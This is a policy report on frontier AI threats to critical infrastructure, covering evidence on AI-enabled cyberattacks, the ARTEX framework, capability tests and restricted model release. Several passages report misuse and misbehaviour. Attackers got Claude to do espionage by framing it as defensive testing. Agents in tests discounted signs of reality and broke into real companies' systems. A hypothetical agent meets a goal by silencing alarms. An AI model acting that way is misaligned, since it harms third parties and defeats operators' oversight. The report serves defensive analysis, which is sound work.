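# Protecting critical infrastructure from frontier AI and coordinating states against its criminal and terrorist misuse

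## What critical infrastructure is and how frontier AI can harm it

Critical infrastructure means the systems, such as power, payments and transport, whose failure would seriously harm public safety, the economy or national security. *The Invisible Backbone*, a policy paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes the definition used in US law since 2001, which covers systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health and safety. Private companies make up about 80 percent of the US owners and operators, according to OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things*, so the government has to work mostly through them to protect this infrastructure.

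Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the agents that run on them. An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. With the right permissions, an agent can respond to a faulty pump by reading the maintenance log, ordering the part and booking the crew, whereas a chatbot asked about the pump returns text. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers that training produces). Its developer cannot recall it, see how people use it or stop them from removing its safeguards. Since autumn 2026, US federal agencies have called artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, so the term in an American government document does not imply AI beyond human ability.

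Engineers separate information technology (IT), the office computers that handle records, email and accounts, from operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. At a power company, the billing system is IT and the controller that opens a circuit breaker is OT. A bank has little OT beyond its cash machines and the cooling in its data centres. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that when an AI model fails at a bank, a customer may get a needless fraud alert, but when an AI-enabled control system fails at a utility, the power may go out. The comparison is right about the type of damage, since a bank can usually reverse a wrong payment but nobody can reverse an explosion. However, it understates the harm a bank failure can do, because a broken payment system can stop wages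 and purchases across a country.

All three industries already use AI. Banks have used it to detect fraud for more than a decade. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* gives everyday examples from the other two: utilities use it to balance load and detect unusual behaviour on the grid, and transport systems use it to coordinate traffic and predict disruption. Much of this is older, narrower machine learning, but operators are now also bringing in general-purpose models and, more recently, groups of agents that advise on decisions.

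### Four routes to harm

Frontier AI can damage infrastructure in four ways, which call for different defences. People can use it to carry out attacks. An AI system inside the infrastructure can make mistakes or be manipulated. Many operators can fail at the same time because they depend on the same model or supplier. An AI agent can do damage that its user did not intend.

Attackers use AI to study a target, write convincing messages to its staff, adapt malicious code and find vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an intruder do things the owner has not permitted. Meserole (2026) reported in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a US House subcommittee, that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had already used AI agents at several stages of their operations. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google,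 Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He also pointed out that small operators in water, energy and health care have thin defences. Until now, skilled attackers often had no reason to bother with them, but cheap automated labour removes that protection. He warned too about developers who train a model on the answers of a stronger one and then release it openly, because the new model gains the stronger one's abilities without its safeguards. This concern holds even though several Forum members sell closed models and benefit from the argument.

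*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, found that even with AI, carrying an attack over from office IT to industrial equipment takes knowledge of the site, its protocols and its physical process. But the review's literature search ended in January 2026, and models have improved a good deal since.

An operator's AI system can fail without an attacker. It may give different answers to the same question, or meet conditions unlike those in its training. Someone can also tamper with the material it learns from or looks up. For example, an altered manual could lead a control-room assistant to recommend an unsafe switching action. Testing may miss such tampering, because a hidden flaw can stay inactive until a particular trigger appears, and the test data may not include that trigger. Staff add to the danger when they trust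 fluent advice too readily (automation bias) or paste plans and settings into an unapproved public chatbot (shadow AI). Meserole's rule of thumb is that in higher-risk uses, no single agent should be able to read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside all at once, because that combination raises the risk of data theft, though this restriction makes the agent less useful.

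Shared dependence is hard to see from inside any one company. Two rival banks may buy different products that call the same model in the same data centre, so one bad update or intrusion upstream would affect both. The usual remedy is to use two suppliers, which works only if they fail independently. Suppose each of two AI services is down 1 percent of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both are down together for just under an hour a year. If half of each service's downtime comes from a cloud provider they share, both are down together for nearly two days a year. The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) reports that researchers at the university and at Zurich Insurance Group found this kind of hidden overlap among seemingly independent AI systems. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) says the overlap extends beyond infrastructure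 to data and patterns of decision-making. An insurer has a stake in the question, since it would have to pay for many failures at once. Pendleton and colleagues add that AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications, and the companies that supply those increasingly need AI. A blackout could therefore disable an AI tool that the grid operator was relying on to restore power.

An agent can also do harm with no attacker and no malfunction in the usual sense. For example, an engineer might tell an agent to cut the number of false alarms at a substation. The agent could satisfy that instruction by raising every alarm threshold, but the control room would then get no warning of real faults. Thapa and colleagues describe the general problem as a gap between the specified objective and what the operation needs. Speed makes this gap more dangerous, because an agent may complete an irreversible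 series of steps before anyone has reviewed the first. If the agent's connections reach beyond its owner's network, the damage may affect third parties.

The main protection here is bounded deployment, which means limiting an AI system's permissions, connections and possible consequences, requiring human approval for important actions, and having a way to undo them. This also helps against manipulation, because an attacker cannot trick an agent into opening a breaker it has no means of opening.

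### Why ordinary security advice fits badly

Standard advice for an office is to install patches (updates that fix vulnerabilities) promptly, replace old machines, test often and disconnect anything that looks infected. Much of that is impractical in a power station. Controllers may be decades old and no longer supported by their makers. The plant runs day and night, and engineers can test or change equipment only in short maintenance windows. If a plant shuts down for maintenance once a year, a flaw that becomes public a week after the shutdown can stay unpatched for fifty-one weeks. AI shortens the time an attacker needs to exploit the flaw, but the plant must still wait for its next shutdown to patch it.

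Cutting off a controller while it regulates pressure or voltage may cause the accident the defenders feared, whereas taking an infected laptop off the network only interrupts someone's work for an afternoon. Operators therefore have little tolerance for false alarms, especially from a defence that acts on its own.

Pendleton and colleagues note that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with the resulting threats ever since. They expect AI to be harder to back out of than the internet, because it will gradually replace staff and leave fewer chances for people to step in.

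Thapa and colleagues argue that much AI-security research overlooks these conditions. Researchers tend to assume that they can inspect a model, repeat an experiment and retrain when they like, but an operator often has a vendor's sealed product and little time to intervene. The review proposes judging a defence by the time from the start of unsafe behaviour to its effective containment. That includes the time people take to check the alert, interpret it and find someone with the authority to act, so a highly accurate detector can still do badly on this measure. General principles such as "human oversight" also fall short, because they do not specify who may switch the system off during a night shift.

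### Who is responsible for what

Operators carry the first responsibility. They choose what to install, set its permissions and keep the service running, and they are usually the first to notice trouble. Sector regulators, such as bank supervisors and rail safety authorities, set requirements for one industry and can penalise firms that ignore them. A national cyber agency, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the United States, works across industries. It collects reports, warns operators and helps during an attack, mostly by giving advice. AI developers test their models, build in safeguards and watch for misuse. They can close an abuser's account, but they can't stop the abuser from running a copy of an open-weight model on their own computer. Police investigate and make arrests, generally after the damage is done, and they need another state's help when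 the evidence is abroad.

Problems tend to start at the boundaries between these jobs. Existing rules often don't make clear who approves a model update, who checks where a component came from, who may order a return to manual operation and who reports an incident. A vendor and an operator can each assume that the other is handling these tasks.

AI is not a designated critical infrastructure sector in the US, so it has no lead agency or formal coordinating body of its own. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the President to designate it as one. Under CISA's criteria for a new sector, the disagreement is about whether existing arrangements already manage the risk and whether designation would improve coordination. Meserole told Congress that strengthening the channels developers already have with government would be faster and more effective than building new institutions. He may be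 right about the speed, but those channels are voluntary, so a company can stop using them.

Leadership inside the US government is also unclear. The White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a "coordinated, whole-of-government effort". But *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was missing from public discussions of the task force, and experts told Geller that the group could have trouble working with operators without the agency.

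### What became of two earlier attempts

In November 2023 the United Kingdom hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. New Zealand joined a year later. The signatories defined frontier AI much as above, but also included narrow systems with comparably dangerous abilities. They saw substantial risks in deliberate misuse and loss of control, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. The declaration does not use the term "critical infrastructure", and it provides for no deadlines, inspections or penalties.

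The declaration's main legacy is a set of testing bodies, though it does not oblige any state to act on what they find. The UK government told Parliament that it had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead a report on the state of the science. Institutes from several countries formed a network and first met in San Francisco in November 2024. At the same time, NIST, the US standards institute, announced a US taskforce to test advanced models in areas including critical infrastructure. Both governments have since renamed their institutes, which are now the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

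The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) attempted a more detailed division of labour. In April 2024 it set up an AI Safety and Security Board of company heads and civil-society members (Department of Homeland Security, 2024), and that November it released a roles and responsibilities framework prepared in consultation with its members. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) called it the first AI framework specific to US critical infrastructure. The framework proposed voluntary responsibilities for five groups: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society, and the public sector. For instance, DHS proposed that cloud providers review the hardware and software in their supply chains, and that developers support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks. It sorted the dangers into attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems,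 and failures of design and implementation, with no separate category for many operators failing at once.

On 20 January 2025, the day the administration that created the board left office, the acting secretary ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees. One senator called this "brash and shortsighted" in a letter on the website of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025). The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) then abolished the board itself from 7 March. The framework that the board helped to shape was always voluntary, so companies can still follow it.

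The same notice abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which probably did more practical harm. CIPAC had let companies and officials discuss cyber risks candidly, under an exemption from open-meeting rules. After it closed, the oil and natural gas sector stopped passing its cyber working group's findings to the federal government, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank. ANCHOR-CI replaced CIPAC in July 2026, nearly sixteen months later. CISA manages it and appoints the members, who sit on councils for sectors, cross-sector threats, industries and regions, according to the news site CyberScoop. In November the White House task force was still discussing how operators might describe attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force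 met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

### Five risk dynamics and the tasks that follow

The CSIRO review, from August 2026, offers a more systematic way to decide what work the dangers call for. Thapa and colleagues coded 226 sources by how AI changes the security of infrastructure, rather than by the type of attack each source described. They identified five "risk dynamics", and one source could count towards several.

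| Risk dynamic | What it covers | Sources | Tasks that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | New abilities for attackers and defenders | 157 | Judge the threat; decide who may use the strongest models; equip defenders |
| Infiltration | Compromise through data, models and suppliers, often before installation | 65 | Trace where components come from; control updates |
| Propagation | Failures that spread through shared models, data and automated decisions | 23 | Map dependencies; contain failures before they cross between systems |
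| Control | Loss of effective human authority over what a system does | 40 | Bound deployments; monitor them as they run; keep a safe fallback |
| Response | The ability to detect, contain and recover | 35 | Train staff; prepare for AI incidents; report them |

Pursuing criminals across borders, countering extremist use and getting states to cooperate are further tasks, because no operator can do them alone.

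The source counts measure what people have published, and Thapa and colleagues warn against using them to judge how often something happens or how much it matters. Researchers have published least on propagation because they can rarely observe a failure spreading from one sector to another, but it may have some of the gravest consequences. The five dynamics also worsen one another. For example, an operator without an inventory of its AI systems cannot trace a compromised supplier, and its staff may not know which system to switch off during an incident.

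## Judging how serious the threat to infrastructure is

Officials deciding whether to order emergency measures and utilities deciding whether to pay for a night security team have plenty of evidence about AI-enabled attacks, but few of the figures are comparable. There are four kinds of evidence, and each is incomplete.

| Kind of evidence | Who produces it | What it can establish | What it usually misses |
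|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Victims, regulators, firms hired to respond | That a break-in happened and what it cost | Whether AI was involved; break-ins nobody noticed |
| Government alerts | Police and cyber agencies | That attackers are using a method against several sectors | Totals, victims' names, how far the intruders got |
| Developers' misuse reports | AI companies | What attackers asked a model to do, step by step | Attacks that use another company's model or an open-weight one |
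| Capability tests | Government institutes and AI companies | What a model can do under set conditions | Whether anyone will try it, and how real defenders would react |

Before relying on any item, it helps to check what its source counted, how anyone knew AI was involved, how far the intruders got, and whether the source drew on the same cases as another report. People easily forget the last check, but agencies cited one another's alerts freely in autumn 2026, so several alerts may rest on one investigation.

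### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first detailed public case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The report attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people intervening at a handful of decision points. The attackers got Claude to do this work by presenting it as defensive testing for a legitimate security company.

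Anthropic's report is strong evidence of how the group used AI, because a developer can see the attackers' instructions and the model's replies, which victims and police normally cannot. It is weaker evidence of what happened inside the victims' networks. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces that other defenders could look for in their own records. The 80 to 90 percent figure measures the AI's share of the work, and a person may still have made the few choices that mattered most. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes overstated its results, for instance by presenting public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its work.

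A year later, in the campaigns of autumn 2026, human attackers still chose the targets and supervised the runs, according to ThreatRoundup's news summary *FBI* (2026). But more people could carry out such attacks, because the necessary software was by then free.

### The alerts of late 2026

Most of the autumn's alerts concern ARTEX, a program that a developer released on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. The developer described it as a tool for penetration testing, in which an organisation authorises someone to break into its systems to find weaknesses. The user states a goal in ordinary language and AI agents carry out the steps. ARTEX has no AI model of its own and connects to outside ones.

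The US Federal Bureau of Investigation's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework*, issued on 13 November 2026, dates criminal use of ARTEX to August at the latest and warns that people with minimal technical skill can now run complex attacks on many targets at once. It reports that some intruders went from choosing a target to having administrator-level access in under three hours, and that attackers stole personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The FBI found that attackers mostly connected ARTEX to cheap Chinese models, which showed no visible safeguards when the user presented the job as a penetration test. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore miss most of this activity even if they policed their own accounts perfectly.

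The notice lists ten sectors that attackers had targeted, including energy, finance, health care and telecommunications, but not transport. It does not give the number of victims in each, so readers cannot tell a sector with one victim from a sector with a hundred.

One of the FBI's figures appears in two versions. In its notice, the FBI wrote that a compromise affecting customers of ConnectWise, a software supplier, "enabled access" to more than 2,250 downstream tenants, meaning separate customer accounts. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a local news site's reprint of the notice six days later, has "attempted sign-ins" to the same number. An attempted sign-in can fail, so the second version could mean far fewer break-ins. Anyone who wants to use the figure should ask the FBI which wording is correct, and use the weaker one until it answers.

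The bureau's second notice, on 5 December, extended the warning from one tool to the whole class, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) reported campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, in several critical infrastructure sectors, "including government and law enforcement". It gave no count of incidents. According to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, it also did not name the targeted agencies, identify those responsible or announce any arrests.

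The December notice is more useful for its description of how AI agents behave. They make decisions quickly, alter and retry failed requests, and use newly found passwords. The FBI therefore advises organisations to let their systems automatically disable stolen credentials and isolate infected machines, and to have staff review the action afterwards. This is sensible for an office network, but less so for industrial controllers, which are often unsafe to disconnect.

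CISA's evidence is closer to first-hand, because the agency helped the victims. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (CISA, 2026) uses the agencies' term for ARTEX and its rivals, and reports that by November CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" involving these tools at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. CISA's statement establishes that the tools have reached American infrastructure companies, but not how many, or whether the intruders got any further than the office email.

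Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its own alert, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, on 24 November. The agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that attackers were combining the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to commercial models. CyberScoop also reports the agency's view that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The phrase "marked rise" doesn't give the size of the increase, and the public can't check the claim without a starting figure.

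These alerts provide less independent evidence than one might expect from their number. Canadian officials, for example, also described intrusions that took under three hours, according to Greig. Their account may independently confirm the FBI's finding, or both may describe the same cases. CISA credits the Canadian agency with contributing to its alert and refers readers to the alerts from the FBI and the NCSC.

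### Counting the breaches

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose roughly eightfold, from fewer than 7 to about 52.

Something clearly happened in Japan that October, but it is harder to say how much of it involved AI. The 830 reports cover unauthorised access of every sort, and although many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, the total doesn't count those separately. One intrusion at a shared supplier can also lead dozens of its customers to file their own reports. The figure is a poor guide to sabotage because it comes from a privacy regulator. An intruder who changed a pump's settings without touching personal data might never appear in it.

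Other counts show a much smaller rise. Greig reports that firms that help victims after an attack told Reuters they had seen between 30 and 100 percent more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. Those firms count only their own clients, and they can take on a limited number. The lowest count is Switzerland's, with five confirmed attacks involving AI agents, according to ThreatRoundup. Five and 830 can both be right, because the Swiss count includes only attacks where an agent's involvement has been proved. Investigators often can't get that proof, since the agent runs on the attacker's computer and may leave the same traces on the victim's systems as any other intruder.

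Similar caution applies to the breaches that many American bodies disclosed in the same weeks. Greig's list includes the departments of Defense, Treasury and Transportation. The breaches happened in the same season as the ARTEX alerts, which is a reason to investigate a link but does not establish one.

### What 8,427 consoles can and cannot show

The most quoted number of the autumn is a count of consoles for the tool ARTEX, not of attacks made with it. Users control ARTEX through a web page, or console, and many leave theirs visible to the whole internet. Every copy has the same small browser icon, so researchers can identify the consoles in internet scan records. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports one such count, for 1 June to 24 November.

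The developer removed ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse. The researchers found 8,427 consoles, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the removal.

This is good evidence that the tool spread and that removing the original did not stop it. The number of new consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal. Someone posted an English translation on the day the original was removed, and by late November users had copied it more than 6,900 times. But ARTEX was already spreading quickly before the removal, so these figures don't show that the removal caused the growth. The other 831 consoles had appeared before 8 October, most of them evidently in September and the first days of October.

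The figure is an unreliable count of attackers and could be too high or too low. The researchers counted internet addresses, so a console that moves to a new server is counted twice. The median console stayed reachable for 8 days, and someone who moved at that pace for the 47 days from the takedown to 24 November would appear about six times. Many consoles also belong to researchers and to red teams, specialists whom organisations employ to test their defences by attacking them. However, the count misses consoles behind firewalls, and a single group can do a great deal of damage. According to ThreatRoundup, the security company CrowdStrike tied one group using ARTEX to an October campaign against more than 200 organisations.

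Other sources reported lower totals. Lake (2026) of the internet-scanning company Censys gave a figure of 1,465 exposed hosts in early November in *ARTEX*, and the FBI cited over 1,600. These appear to be counts at a single point in time, whereas 8,427 is everything seen in almost six months. The closest equivalent in the larger count is the roughly 4,200 consoles online in its final week.

TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of some 1,400 exposed copies ran alongside other malicious tools. This is the best evidence of how many of the copies are hostile, but it is weak because red teams use many of the same tools.

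The 8-day median may be the most practical number here for an operator. A list of hostile addresses goes out of date within weeks, and the FBI warns that an address on its list may since have passed to an innocent user. Closing forgotten supplier portals and old login pages, which the FBI identifies as ARTEX's favoured way in, will probably protect a utility for longer than blocking listed addresses.

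### Break-ins that nobody ordered

Some of the year's most informative incidents had no attacker. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository, a site where programmers download code for their own products.

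Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. It still judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developer intends, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The assessment did not cover a fifth case, reported by British government testers.

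Other developers have had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had got into another company's systems (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). Meta and Google both confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems. According to Reuters, OpenAI has also disclosed that agents left a test environment and hacked other systems.

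Better network isolation would have prevented the harm, but Anthropic's finding about the ignored evidence still matters to anyone who runs machinery. Suppose a rail company tests an agent on a copy of its signalling network, and an engineer has left one cable connected to the real one. The agent may see several signs that trains are moving and carry on with the exercise. Telling a model that it is in a simulation therefore does not contain it, and may make it less careful.

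The incidents are also evidence of models' ability to enter outside systems. In one respect they are better evidence than a laboratory test, because the targeted companies had real systems and no warning. But we can't calculate a success rate from them, because nobody has published how many times models tried and failed.

### What the models can do in tests

Capability tests show how often models succeed at hacking tasks, which incident reports don't. The UK AI Security Institute gives advanced models hacking exercises graded by the experience a person would need. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth of the time in early 2024. During 2025 the institute also tested the first model to complete an expert-level task, which usually requires more than ten years' experience. The report estimated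 that the length of task a model could finish unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months.

Single exercises don't test the hardest part of an intrusion, which is linking many steps without losing track. The institute therefore built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Developers have released stronger models since.

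The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the test did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. How much this overstates the model's ability depends on the target. According to the FBI, ARTEX generates so much traffic that it may well trigger alerts, but it can finish before anyone has organised a response. A large bank with analysts on duty all night is therefore much harder to attack than the test network, but a small water company that doesn't check its alerts over the weekend is not much harder.

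The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and more than a hundred experts helped to write, reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that criminals and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI in their operations. It also found that it remained uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more. The report predates ARTEX. The autumn's incidents suggest that attackers gained first, at least against organisations with poor basic security, but successful defences rarely make the news, so the record is biased towards successful attacks.

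### Faster and cheaper, or something new?

The agencies that raised the alarm also say that the attacks are familiar. According to CISA, the frameworks let attackers work faster, pursue more targets and try more routes, but don't change their techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. The NCSC, quoted by Martin, likewise found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". On this view, the defences an operator needs are also familiar: installing patches, limiting what each account can do and taking unnecessary systems off the internet.

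That is persuasive as advice on what to do, but it can mislead as an estimate of the danger because the number of attempts also matters. Suppose a well-known attack works on one target in 200. A criminal crew that can try 20 targets a month will succeed about once in ten months. If agents let the same crew try 2,000 a month, it will succeed about ten times a month with no new technique. Many of the additional victims would be the kind of small operators Meserole warned Congress about.

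The claim that nothing is new has at least one reported exception. According to Greig, Amazon reported that Chinese hackers breaking into universities in Asia had allegedly used Cairn, a framework similar to ARTEX, to discover a zero-day vulnerability. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists and prompt patching offers no protection. One alleged case does not overturn the general finding, but similar cases are worth watching for because a regular supply of zero-days would undo much of the agencies' reassurance.

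The NCSC has sounded much more alarmed elsewhere. Its post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* argues that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years and blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. How alarming that forecast is depends on what counts as an attack. It is much bolder if an attack has to cause a power cut than if stealing a customer file from a power company is enough, since CISA had already handled incidents at American infrastructure organisations by November.

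The two messages are compatible, because the calmer one describes the attacks of autumn 2026 and the other describes what models are becoming able to do. Which one should guide a decision depends mostly on how long the decision will last. A security manager choosing this week's work should follow the calmer one and fix known flaws. A utility buying controllers it will keep for twenty years should plan for attackers much more capable than today's, including those using open-weight models, which trail the best closed models by only months.

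### Has AI caused a physical failure?

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that attackers had used AI to black out a grid, stop a railway or damage industrial equipment. The attacks the FBI describes range from studying the target to stealing its data. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the NCSC found some attacks caused downtime, but the NCSC was describing attempts on internet-facing services, and a website outage is much less serious than a substation outage.

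The timing of an outage is not enough evidence to call it an AI attack, but a run of American failures in November shows how easily people can assume a link. A widespread Microsoft 365 outage began on Thursday 12 November. The next day, when the FBI issued its first ARTEX notice, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded aircraft nationwide for hours. Several large banks had problems the following Monday. Stanton (2026) reported in *What is ARTEX?* that officials had not linked any of the outages to ARTEX, AI or a cyberattack, though the full circumstances of some remained unclear. By December officials had attributed most of the disruptions to technical faults, according to Skinner, while the Department of Agriculture had reported a cybersecurity incident.

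The absence of a confirmed case is somewhat reassuring and fits the CSIRO review's finding that industrial attacks require knowledge of the particular site, but it would be more reassuring if operators kept better records. Robert M. Lee, chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos, writes in *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026) that too many organisations do not monitor their operational technology, or wrongly assume that their IT monitoring covers it. Dragos sells such monitoring, so it has an interest in the claim, but the reasoning is sound. If a plant keeps no record of the commands its controllers receive, its engineers may be unable to tell after an outage whether the cause was an intruder, one of their own AI tools or a worn-out part.

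## Deciding who may use the most capable models

Developers, increasingly with governments involved, decide whether to release a model that can find flaws in a water company's software, and the company has no say. Developers can test a model before release, give it to defenders first, check the identity of people who want its more dangerous abilities, and watch for misuse and close accounts. Governments can also use the law to delay or withdraw a model.

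### Testing before release

Testers try to establish what a model can do and how easily someone can get round its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute uses a simulated company network to test what models can do. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 before its launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets round safeguards across a wide range of forbidden tasks. Anthropic still thought it likely that somebody would find one eventually, and wrote that narrower jailbreaks work on every developer's models.

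Testing makes developers less likely to release a dangerous model unknowingly, but it can't cover everything that users later learn to do with the model. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), people have gotten stronger hacking abilities from existing models by running them with better software and more computing time. ARTEX is an example of such software.

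A US executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The White House finalised a testing framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October, outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covered, or whether it stopped developers from sharing them with other governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). If the framework did prevent sharing, the British institute could lose the early access its tests depend on.

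Outside auditors may soon add another check. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed with the White House to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

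### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Staged release means giving a capable model first to selected users, such as defenders of important software, so that they can fix flaws before attackers have a similar tool. In the best-known case, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, on 7 April 2026 and offered it to members of a programme called Project Glasswing instead of putting it on general sale.

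Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking skill to its broader ability to understand and change complex software. By launch, it had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the software developer Willison (2026) noted that these included serious ones in every major operating system and web browser, and he thought restricting access to the model was necessary.

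Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, all American. They are three big cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), two chip designers (Nvidia and Broadcom), two security software companies (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), Cisco, Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. None of the eleven runs a power grid, a water system or a railway. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

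Starting with software makers made sense because when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, it protects every utility that installs the update, including those that have never heard of Glasswing. This approach works less well for software the big suppliers don't write, such as the code in an old pump controller or a bank's own payment system, and it does nothing for a utility that can't install the update.

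By 2 June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That is about 180 a day, and someone has to confirm each one, report it to the software's maintainers, write a patch and get users to install it. Anthropic says these steps are now the bottleneck. Many partners also use the model to write patches. But volunteers maintain a lot of open-source software, and at launch Anthropic committed $100 million in model usage credits and only $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

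The same announcement extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, adding power, water, health care and communications, which the first group had barely covered. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A small utility, which serves far fewer people, has to hope that its suppliers are in the programme and that their patches reach it in time.

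Foreign governments and banks had been asking for access since April. Germany's chief banking supervisor urged European governments to approach Anthropic or the US administration, according to The Next Web's *Europe's finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was due to be the first EU body to get the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The Milan policy institute IEP Bocconi lists eleven of the countries in the June expansion in *AI's Cyber Threat Demands a European Response*, including France, Germany, India and Japan, as well as NATO and the EU. Britain is not on that list, and British banks still had no access in mid-July, according to Seers's *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*. British officials had been able to test the model for months by then, but their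 access did not let banks search their own code.

The Bocconi article also warns that wider circulation makes the model more likely to reach the wrong people. Suppose each organisation has a 0.5 percent chance per year of letting an outsider use its access. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one such lapse in a given year is about 22 percent. With 200, it is about 63 percent. Anthropic can cancel a stolen account, so such a lapse is much less serious than theft of the model itself, but an intruder might need only a few hours to find something useful.

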